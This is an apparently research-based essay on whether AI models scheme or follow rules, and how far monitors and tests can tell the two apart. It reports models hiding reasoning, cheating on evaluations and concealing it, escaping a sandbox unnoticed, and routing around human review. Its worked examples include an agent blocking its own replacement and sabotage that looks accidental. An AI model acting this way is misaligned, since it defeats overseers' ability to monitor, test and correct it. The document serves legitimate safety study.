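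Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs, and in 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input.

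These models seem to have predicted what a grader wanted and acted accordingly, which is one part of scheming. The results show no sign that they had any aim beyond the test. A student who misreads an exam question makes the same kind of mistake. The behaviour could also come from a learned rule, such as being more careful when a prompt looks like a safety test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a case that fits this explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 pretended to be more aligned than it was when evaluators paraphrased some well-known test prompts, but not when they used the original wording. METR interpreted this to mean that training had taught the model to behave well on those particular prompts.

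Researchers have so far found several ingredients of scheming in real models, but not a model with a long-term plan of its own. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models coding work in a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed instance. However, a model that schemed successfully would produce the same result. Apollo Research (2026) argues that a model's awareness of being evaluated could undermine tests of this kind, which observe only what the model does. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its own risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect.

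### What written reasoning leaves out

The simplest way to learn the reasoning behind a model's behaviour is to read its chain of thought. A scheming model with a complicated plan might have to write some of it there. Google's developers consider chain-of-thought monitoring one of their most effective techniques, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*.

But models can do a lot of reasoning without writing it down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and stopped them from writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model could solve this way would take such a student about six minutes. Working out that a grader would dislike an answer is probably much easier than solving any of these problems, so a model may not need to write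 that reasoning down.

Models also leave out reasoning about things they do. AISI had five leading models attempt cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five tried to cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some of them wrote almost nothing about the step where they tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, they admitted to it and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone, but someone reading only their written reasoning would have missed much of the cheating.

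Google found by accident that training can make the problem worse. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts that improve a score without properly doing the task also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes the effects, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

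If the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that a reader of the reasoning would miss rose from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google did not use the run in any model it released. The model need not have planned to hide anything. Training penalised certain words, so the model used fewer of them, much as Ofria's organisms came to pause in the test environment.

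A model that expects someone to read its reasoning might also deliberately leave things out. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out a topic when told to, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, the models' reasoning also contained odd private vocabulary. "Watchers" usually meant human overseers, but the researchers could find no stable meaning for phrases such as "disclaim illusions".

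Written reasoning is still useful for monitoring, particularly on difficult tasks. AISI found that models struggle to keep a topic out of their reasoning over tens of thousands of words, and Mowshowitz notes that Argon does worse on hard tasks when it tries to evade this kind of monitoring. A long, complicated scheme would therefore be hard to hide, but it is much easier for a model to recognize a test and answer politely without writing down why.

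Watching only a model's actions has limits too. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

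### Deception without a deceptive thought

If written reasoning and actions are both unreliable guides, developers might look for deceptive thoughts in a model's activations and train the model not to have them. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that this could fail even if the detection tools worked as intended. He reasons that if deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at finding and using helpful facts may well find this one. In his view, deception therefore does not come from a special kind of thought.

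Soares tells a story about an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology lab. Its developers have trained it against deception so thoroughly that it automatically shuts down any thought that looks like a step towards deceiving them. While checking a plan for problems, the AI notices that longer instructions lead to longer delays. The delays happen because people are reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think about that because its training blocks thoughts about how to avoid review. It extrapolates from the pattern that a very long set of instructions might lock up the lab for 200 years.

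The AI therefore looks for the cause of the delays and finds that they depend on how unusual the instructions are and have something to do with the operators. At that point its thoughts start to shut down. Another part of the system detects that the work has stalled and tries a technique that has worked on many other problems: it translates the situation into an abstract network of points and connections and searches for a route to the goal. Some of the points represent operators, and the numbers on the connections represent how carefully each operator tends to check the AI's work. The search produces a plan to send a dozen or so small requests, wait for a particular day of the week, and then send the long one.

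The AI has found a way around human review, although no single step looked deceptive. The training against deception had no effect on the search because that training had never applied to abstract networks. Extending it to them might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic through a computer network. The AI's aim in the story is to keep the lab running, which isn't even sinister.

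Soares admits that the details are implausible and expects real systems to reason in stranger ways. The story also depends on his assumptions that the AI is very good at combining general techniques in new ways, and that its developers have blocked deceptive thoughts without changing what the AI would gain from deception. One solution he considers is to build an AI for which deceiving its operators really wouldn't help, so that it could consider deception freely and decide against it. The other is to make sure the AI never combines its techniques in the wrong way. He thinks this is possible, but it would require understanding the AI's thinking much more deeply than developers who hope to train deception away seem to expect.

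If Soares is right, a monitor that looks for planning has an advantage over one that looks for deceptive thoughts. Nobody can list in advance every form a deceptive thought might take, but in his story the AI gets around the operators by searching for actions that achieve its goal. A monitor that could recognise such a search would have something to detect even if the AI's reasoning never included the word "deceive" or any concept close to it.

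The AI searches in this way all the time, and most of its searches are what its developers want, so a monitor that flagged them all would be useless. A useful monitor would have to detect that some of the points in the network stand for the people who check the AI's work. It would also have to recognise planning in a form that the AI had only just invented, which may look very different from the examples the monitor's designers used to build it. If the developers trained the AI to avoid setting off the monitor, they might end up, as Google did by accident, with a system that does the same things with fewer visible signs.

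## Why rule-like dispositions may be more predictable, and how they fail

Developers could rely less on detecting dangerous plans if they gave models firm habits of rejecting them. Many safety researchers like this idea because tests seem to predict the behavior of a model with rule-like dispositions better than that of a planner.

If the coding agent stops and reports every limit set by an operator that it encounters, its behaviour depends only on whether it recognises the limit. Testers can write thousands of harmless tasks that contain limits and count how often it stops. If it stops in all of 3,000 tasks drawn at random from the kind it will do at work, they can be 95 per cent confident that it will fail to stop in fewer than about one in 1,000 such tasks. That estimate holds after release as long as the cues stay similar.

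An outcome-directed agent's behavior also depends on its options and on how likely it thinks each one is to succeed. The same 3,000 tasks would show how it behaves given its options and perceived odds at the time. If either changes later, the testers' estimate may no longer apply.

Testers can't easily close this gap by putting the dangerous options into the test. In the sixth essay of his series, Carlsmith calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". The only direct way to find out whether an AI would reject a real chance to escape human control is to give it one, and if it accepts, nobody can fix it and try again. A simulated chance is safer, but the model may recognise it as a test. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a more capable AI has dangerous options in more places. An AI that was good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to. Carlsmith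 still thinks prediction is possible. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one.

Rule-like behaviour is easier to predict only if testers know which cue the rule depends on. The program that learned to move right instead of going to the coin followed a rigid rule, but anyone who thought the coin was its cue would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

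### Ruling an action out

An agent that dislikes forbidden steps, but has no rule against them, may still take them if the reward is large enough. For the invented agent, complying is worth 60, power is worth 100, the steps needed to get power subtract 30, and failure is worth −50, so it goes rogue once its chance of success passes about 92 per cent. If its developers make it dislike those steps more, so that they subtract 45, even certain success is worth only 55, and the agent always complies. But if the power on offer then rises to 200, certain success is worth 155, and the agent will again go rogue if success is likely enough.

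Suppose instead that the agent first discards every plan containing a forbidden step, then chooses the best of the rest. Only compliance is left, so the agent complies whether its chance of success is 50, 99 or 100 per cent, even if power is worth 10,000. Testers no longer need to know the agent's odds or how much it values power, only whether it recognises a forbidden step.

In November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith argued that much of the safety of AI systems should rest on motives like this. He was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence acting on them would destroy everything people value. Carlsmith accepts that even slightly wrong aims could be disastrous in an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard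 as it can. But he thinks developers should try to build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that this depends most on whether an AI is motivated to reject rogue actions.

A rule-like motive applies to the action itself. An agent with a prohibition on lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It would refuse to lie now even if it foresaw that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the total number of lies it tells. Similarly, an AI that simply follows instructions would obey an order to shut down, even though it could then follow no more instructions, whereas an AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over time would have a reason to resist.

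Carlsmith expects rule-like motives to tolerate more error than long-term aims do, and draws an analogy to image recognition. A program can label new photographs of cats correctly even if its concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours. But if the same program is used to search for the most catlike image possible, the search will exploit any difference between the two concepts, and the result may look nothing like a cat. Rejecting rogue actions is more like labelling photographs. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The AI may still be honest in every case that matters. Even when it isn't, it may not seek power, because choosing the most schmonest action doesn't generally require power.

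He admits that some AIs will have to pursue long-term outcomes, because people will want to tell an AI to make money for them over ten years without breaking the law. The AI would then plan for profit because it was instructed to, much as a virtuous person might work hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. But its planning would be in tension with its respect for the law, because illegal plans would sometimes make more money.

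Carlsmith also advises against making the prohibitions absolute. If they count for too little, the gains from seeking power will outweigh them, and if they count for too much, the AI will be so cautious about breaking them that it is no longer useful. The philosopher William D'Alessandro points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that almost any action has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that could never risk serious harm could do nothing. Developers could allow risks below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary, and it wouldn't help an AI whose every option exceeded it. An AI forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction should not treat the two as equally forbidden. But once a prohibition has a finite weight, the AI's chance of success and how much it stands to gain matter again, though only when the stakes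 are very high.

### Finding a way around

Excluding an action works less well if the agent can find another that does nearly the same thing. Suppose the invented agent, barred from its original plan, has a second route to power that isn't defined as forbidden, and this route brings power worth 95 instead of 100. The agent will take it once the route's chance of success passes 110/115, or about 96 per cent. The developers have then raised the agent's threshold for going rogue from 92 per cent to 96, when they thought they had removed it.

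Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how this might happen repeatedly. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 from its score for that, and it switches to cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They ban it from forcing any drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements for heroin. After one more ban it goes back to helping landladies, and it appears to behave well until it's clever enough to stop the programmers from editing it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives a reason to expect this pattern. The AI chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly, so similar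 behaviour probably does too.

Arbital lists conditions for the problem to arise. The AI must be searching for something, usually a way to reach an outcome, the search space must be too complicated for people to list all the alternatives, and the developers must have failed to define fully what they value. A ban on the centre square works in noughts and crosses because anyone can check that no other square is equivalent. An agent that only follows rules isn't searching for a way to reach the forbidden result, so it has no incentive to find actions that the rules barely allow. The predictability argument is therefore much stronger for an agent that consists of rules than for a planner constrained by rules, and most of the systems that developers want to sell are planners.

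One remedy is to list the kinds of plan an AI may use instead of the kinds it may not. Another is to avoid building an AI that maximises something subject to a few ad hoc penalties. A commenter on the Arbital entry thinks it unlikely that anyone will build one, because the design "looks totally doomed". Carlsmith argues that the danger depends on how many routes the AI has. If there are hundreds, even an AI with ideal human scruples might find one it considered acceptable. But a weaker AI in a well-guarded environment may have very few, and developers may be able to close most of them.

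Steven Byrnes argues that an AI need not treat a constraint as an obstacle. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he points out that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their full intelligence to be one, rather than grudgingly obeying the rules of friendship while looking for loopholes. Byrnes sketches an AI of this kind in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. It scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both. A plan to disempower people now and hand back control later would fit the second idea badly, even though people would end up in control. So would a plan by the AI to rewrite itself so that it no longer cared about humans remaining in control. Byrnes doesn't know whether the idea of humans remaining in control would hold up in strange situations, and he concedes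 that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them.

### Why capable systems might outgrow their rules

Despite this sketch, Byrnes is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things only by imitating people who do them or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. An AI that imitates people copies their decency along with their skills, while one that searches for results will, by default, take whatever actions work.

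Byrnes thinks today's language models get almost all their ability from imitation. He roughly guesses that a model would produce a certain difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1 per cent after learning to predict human text, and 30 per cent after all its later training. Imitation would then make the proof 10⁴⁷ times more likely, and the later training would multiply that by 300. A reader objected that companies increasingly rely on reinforcement learning to train these models. If so, Byrnes would consider the models more dangerous, because reinforcement learning selects for success by any available means. He expects superintelligence to require outcome-directed reasoning whether it comes from language models or a new design.

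Byrnes also thinks a powerful AI that learned mainly from rewards would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". For example, suppose graders always catch lies about well-known facts and never catch lies about obscure ones. A model that never lies and a model that lies only when it won't be caught get the same score on the well-known facts. On the obscure ones, the second model scores higher whenever a lie makes its answer look better, so training favours it.

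This is a serious problem for any rule that training enforces through graders who make mistakes. It may be less severe than Byrnes thinks in a model that starts from human writing and already has some inclination to be honest. Carlsmith points out that the good behaviour of current models carries over reasonably well to situations outside their training, and he complains that pessimists tend to count the failures as evidence and ignore the successes. Byrnes thinks an AI can keep preferences about its own conduct alongside its goals, as people do, but that nobody yet knows how to write a reward that would reliably produce them in the kind of AI he expects.

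### Following the wrong rules well

Even an AI that followed its rules perfectly might be dangerous. D'Alessandro considers what would happen if developers gave a powerful AI a deontological ethics, which requires or forbids certain kinds of action for reasons other than how good their results are. Such an ethics might sound safe because deontological theories usually hold that avoiding harm matters much more than providing benefits.

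But that principle can imply that having children is wrong. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure, and so both harms and benefits that person. The principle permits harming someone only when the benefits are dramatically greater, and the good in a typical life may not be dramatically greater than the bad. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with the principle, but D'Alessandro worries that an AI might not.

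An AI that reached this conclusion might simply refuse to help with fertility treatment. But it might also expect people to use it one day to settle other galaxies, and so to help create at least 10²³ new people. If it wanted to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, it would readily choose to painlessly disable the 10¹⁰ or so people alive now. If it refused to do anything wrong at all, it could still try to persuade everyone to stop having children, and might be extremely persuasive.

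However, these AIs are again planning. The first tries to minimise its own future wrongdoing, whereas Carlsmith's honest agent refuses to lie now even if that means telling five lies later. D'Alessandro's argument is therefore stronger against giving a planner a whole moral theory than against a narrow habit such as leaving supervising processes alone. Another of his examples doesn't depend on long-term planning. Some philosophers deny that the number of people harmed matters in itself, and one version of their view would settle hard choices with a weighted lottery. If an AI followed that rule when choosing between human extinction and the loss of half the population, there would be a one-in-three chance of extinction.

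### Harm without a plan

Real models have also behaved badly in ways that seem to involve little or no planning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to coding requests with insecure code and doesn't disclose the flaws. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans, though the training examples didn't mention such subjects.

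OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. By comparing the model before and after the harmful training, they found several features associated with misaligned "personas". The most important, which they called the toxic persona feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the answers. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make a misaligned model behave well again.

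A model can praise dictators in reply to an idle question just by playing a nasty character, without predicting what its answer will achieve. The experiments don't rule out that such a model plans on longer tasks, but they show that a broad change for the worse can come from something much more like a habit. They also weaken the case that rule-like dispositions are more predictable, because the habit spread far beyond the cues that had produced it. Testers who checked only the model's code would have found security flaws but had no reason to expect remarks about enslaving humanity.

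Other failures don't seem to come from any stable disposition. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They asked models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 10 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that answers 10 half the time and −10 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all the error comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

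The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half, the errors in the longer half were considerably less consistent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. The pattern was therefore not only due to harder questions taking longer. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time.

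Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that future AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

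That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Most of the tasks had a clear right answer, and the researchers believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They expect bias to matter more where training hasn't done so. Random errors are also easier to fix on exam questions than in real-world actions. Averaging E answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about 1/E, but averaging can't undo an irreversible action, such as an agent deleting a database.

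The measure can also make deliberate misconduct look accidental. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one job in 100, and we score sabotage as 1 and honest work as 0. Its average score is 0.01, so the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. Error-incoherence is therefore 99 per cent, even though every act of sabotage was planned. High incoherence doesn't rule out planning.

A monitor that watches only for planning would miss many of these failures. If, for illustration, planning caused 40 of every 100 harmful acts by a company's agents and the monitor caught 90% of those, it would catch 36 of the 100. Even if it detected planning perfectly, it would catch only 40. The acts it misses may be less dangerous on average, because an agent that isn't planning has no reason to hide what it did or wait for a better opportunity, but the company would still need other defences against them.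 OpenAI's results suggest that one could be a second activation monitor that looks for harmful personas.

### Teaching the reasons

Betley and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code had the same flaws, but the model trained on it showed almost none of the wider misalignment. What the model learned apparently depended on why the assistant wrote insecure code, which a simple link between a cue and a response doesn't capture.

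In 2026, Anthropic published research comparing training models on examples of good conduct with training them on the reasons for it. Training on the reasons carried over better to situations unlike those in training. This supports part of Carlsmith's case, since the aim is still a model that rejects bad actions it was never tested on, but it complicates the preference for rules. A model that understands why it shouldn't disable a supervisor may recognise an unfamiliar way of doing so, which a model that has memorised a list of forbidden commands would miss. The model that understands the reason may also decide that it doesn't apply in a particular case, for example because it judges that the supervisor is obviously faulty and the customer needs the tests to pass.

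It also makes monitoring harder. Some reasons concern the action itself, such as "this would deceive her", but many others concern its results. For example, a model might refuse to edit a configuration file because the edit might leave a fault undetected. The model has forecast an outcome and preferred to avoid it, so a monitor that flagged all outcome-directed reasoning would flag this refusal too.

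## Whether behaviour can tell the two apart

A refusal like this can be described as following a rule or as carrying out a plan, and some critics think the same is true of every decision. If every behaviour fits both descriptions equally well, a monitor meant to separate planning from rule-following has nothing to detect.

The mathematics behind this objection comes from Rohin Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), where it supports a different point. Shah argues that maximising some utility function doesn't show that an agent has a goal, because any behaviour maximises one. Even a very intelligent agent, he says, could act with no goal in mind, simply because someone programmed it to. He was replying to the argument, based on results like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that a superintelligent agent must maximise some utility function and must therefore pursue goals.

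To see why, take the coding agent that reports every limit and stops. Call everything it has seen and done so far its history, h, and let π(h) be the action its rule picks after that history. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

At midnight, reporting scores 1 and editing the configuration scores 0. The rule's action also scores 1 at every later step, so no other behaviour could get a higher total. The agent therefore maximises U without ever forecasting anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* constructs a utility function more simply, by valuing the history that actually happened above every other. One of Shah's readers adds that even a screwdriver has a utility function, for passing on whatever turning force someone applies, but calls this a very unhelpful way to think about most things.

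A utility function U defined from a rule is unhelpful because working out U in a new situation requires applying the rule first, so U can't predict anything that the rule didn't already predict. By contrast, the single line "it values a passing test suite at 1 and anything else at 0" predicts both when the outcome-directed agent will edit the file and when it will report. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) turns this difference into a calculation. It describes a system both as a mapping from inputs to outputs and as something that optimises a goal, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which description is more probable given the system's behaviour.

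Shah's argument does not rule out the danger. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the theorems still imply some pressure towards such behaviour. Shah himself thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely pursue goals by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient.

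### Rules rewritten as rankings

Moral philosophers have had a similar argument about whether every moral theory is really about outcomes. A theory that forbids breaking promises can be "consequentialised" by ranking every outcome in which the agent breaks a promise below every outcome in which she doesn't, then requiring her to bring about the best outcome available. James Dreier suggested in 1993 that this might work for any moral view. Douglas Portmore has argued that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart that requires, permits and forbids exactly the same acts.

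Rewriting a rule as a ranking gets harder when keeping one promise means breaking others. Suppose Anna has promised to meet a friend at noon on Monday, but if she goes, she will fall so far behind that she breaks five promises later in the week. To minimise broken promises, she would stay at her desk. Carlsmith's honest agent, however, won't lie now to avoid telling five lies later, and under a similar rule for promises Anna should go. To get this answer from a ranking, we have to count the promise she would break now as much worse than the later ones. If we give it a weight of 10 and each later one a weight of 1, the broken promises total 5 if she goes and 10 if she stays, so going ranks higher.

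But when one of the later promises falls due on Thursday, breaking that one has to count as 10. Anna therefore needs a new ranking for each moment. Her ranking must also differ from everyone else's, since her rule doesn't tell her to break a promise in order to stop five other people breaking theirs. Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that allowing such rankings stretches the word "consequentialist" too far. By his definition, a consequentialist theory gives everybody the same ranking, so rules like Anna's can't be recast as consequentialist. Neither can theories that allow for choices where every option is wrong.

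The difference matters if an agent uses the ranking to choose. Suppose the coding agent will work for 100 nights, with one such choice each night, and its developers plan to replace its reporting rule tomorrow. If it reports and stops tonight, it scores 1 on U tonight and 0 on each of the other 99 nights, because it will be following a different rule. If it breaks the rule tonight to block the replacement, it scores 0 tonight and 99 over the remaining nights. An agent that planned with U would block the replacement, while the rule-following agent would report and stop. We could change U to give the highest score to the history in which the developers replace the rule, but we would need to know what the agent does first.

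### Mixed cases

A system can combine planning and rules within a single task. The reporting agent may have to plan to follow its rule, for example by working out who is on shift so that someone reads its note. The agent that discards forbidden plans and picks the best of the rest also combines planning and rules. A habit can also begin as planning. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero searched ahead during training, and its neural network learned to predict which moves the search would choose, so the network can suggest good moves without searching. Shah describes another in-between case, an agent that pursues a human's goal while it is still learning what the goal is.

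These cases make the distinction a matter of degree, which doesn't make it useless. Doctors treat high blood pressure although no exact reading separates the healthy from the ill. Psychologists often model a mixture of planning and habit in people as a weighted average:

value of an action = w × forecast value + (1 − w) × habitual value.

At w = 0 the agent acts purely from habit, and at w = 1 it purely plans. Suppose the coding agent's forecasts are 0.80 for editing and 0.05 for reporting, as before, and its habitual values are 0 for editing and 1 for reporting. If w is 0.55, editing is worth 0.44 and reporting about 0.48, so the agent reports. If w stays the same but editing's chance of success rises from 80 to 95 per cent, editing is worth about 0.52, so the agent edits. If w is 0.3, the agent reports even when it is certain that editing would work.

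A monitor that could estimate w would therefore be useful even if no real agent had a w of exactly 0 or 1. But a high w isn't dangerous in itself. An agent that carefully plans how to get its note to the night shift may have a higher w than one that half-heartedly considers tampering, so the monitor would also have to detect what the agent is planning for. Someone would also have to decide how high w must be to count as planning, which makes it harder to label the examples used to build and check the monitor.

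### Changing what an outcome is worth

The main reply to the objection is that planners and rule-followers can behave identically and still differ in what would change their behaviour. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a rat that has learned to take three steps and push a lever when it hears a note. If an experimenter moves the rat six steps from the lever, it might take three steps and paw at the air, or walk all the way to the lever. A rat that walks all the way is adapting its movements to reach the lever. A cactus does not adapt its spines to their effect in this way, and keeps growing them even in a greenhouse where nothing will eat it.

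This test still doesn't show why the rat goes to the lever. It might expect food, or it might have a habit of approaching levers whenever the note sounds. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had earned, and others ill after eating the free ones, so each group developed a distaste for one kind. Finally, they put the rats back with a lever that no longer delivered anything.

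The rats that had gone off the lever's pellets pressed less than the others. They had never pressed the lever and received a pellet they disliked, so they couldn't have learned from experience to press less. They must have combined two things they had learned separately: that the lever brings these pellets and that these pellets are nasty. The free pellets served as a control, showing that illness alone hadn't put the rats off pressing levers. In a follow-up, Adams (1982) found that rats with 100 rewarded presses behind them pressed less once they disliked the pellets, whereas rats with 500 kept pressing. With more training, pressing had changed from a means of getting food into a habit. De Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five failed attempts to produce such habits in people through longer training.

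Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a test for people that doesn't require making anyone ill. In their two-step task, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to one set of options 70 per cent of the time and to another set 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. The person then chooses from the set they reach and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so people can win more if they keep learning.

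Suppose someone picks A, lands on the less likely set of options, and wins. Habit would make her pick A again, because it strengthens whatever choice came before a win. If she plans, she will switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the options where she won. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns in people's choices, and a weighted average of the two fitted those choices best.

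Response times can reveal habits and knowledge that don't show in people's choices. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained people to press a particular key for each of several symbols, then swapped some of the keys. People with enough time pressed the new keys and seemed to have lost the habit, but when they had to answer very quickly, they often pressed the old ones. In the two-step task, people slow down after an unlikely result, which suggests that they expected the likely one. Decker and colleagues (2016) found that children slowed down too, although their choices showed no sign of planning. The children apparently knew how the task worked but didn't use that knowledge to choose, much as the reporting agent can explain what would be lost by stopping the job.

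Researchers have also given the two-step task to language models. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz (2023) found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, followed the planner's pattern in its choices. Coda-Forno and colleagues (2024) included the task in *CogBench*, a set of psychology experiments for language models, and found that prompting models to take a step back before answering made their choices more like a planner's.

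These results are weaker evidence of planning than they seem. Akam and colleagues (2015) showed that some habits, such as "after a win on the second set of options, choose B", can produce the planner's pattern in the two-step task without any forecasting. A language model may have learned such a rule from the many published descriptions of the task. Planning can also be mistaken for habit. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that people who received better instructions chose almost entirely like planners, so some of the apparent habit in earlier studies may have been planning based on a misunderstanding of the task.

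### Testing the coding agent

Engineers could run a devaluation test by giving the coding agent the same midnight choice with one fact changed. Suppose the customer has cancelled the project, so nobody needs the tests to pass. An agent that edits the configuration to get a pass should now leave the file alone, while one that edits because training rewarded it for disabling supervisors should still edit it. The engineers could also keep the value of a pass the same but break the link between editing and passing, for example by showing the agent that it will lose access to a necessary database at one o'clock whatever it does. The agent that edits to get a pass should again leave the file alone. The agent that reports by rule should behave the same way in every version, even one where a pass is worth ten times as much.

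Unlike the rats, which had to taste the pellets and fall ill, the agent would learn about the cancellation by reading, so it might have a rule for exactly that, such as "when a project is cancelled, stop work". The engineers can make this explanation less likely by conveying the news indirectly, perhaps through a letter about the customer's bankruptcy, and by varying many other details. If 20 yes-or-no facts affect the best action, a table with a separate answer for every combination needs 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up every reply in such a table. No finite test can rule that machine out, but if an agent gets nearly all of the combinations right after seeing only a few, stored answers are a very poor explanation.

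Timing is also harder to use with a language model than with a person. The nearest equivalent is to limit how much the model can write before it acts and see whether the edit disappears. If the edit disappears, it probably depended on reasoning. If it remains, the model may be acting from habit, or it may have planned without writing anything down, as recent models can on quite difficult problems.

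A more serious difficulty is that the engineers have to know which outcome to devalue. If the model's hidden goal is to get more programs to use its own software library, cancelling one customer's project would barely affect that goal. The model would go on giving honest advice and look like one with a fixed habit of honesty. It might also recognise the test and produce whatever result the engineers hoped for. Devaluation therefore works best on agents that aren't hiding their goals.

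### The Mythos 5 replay

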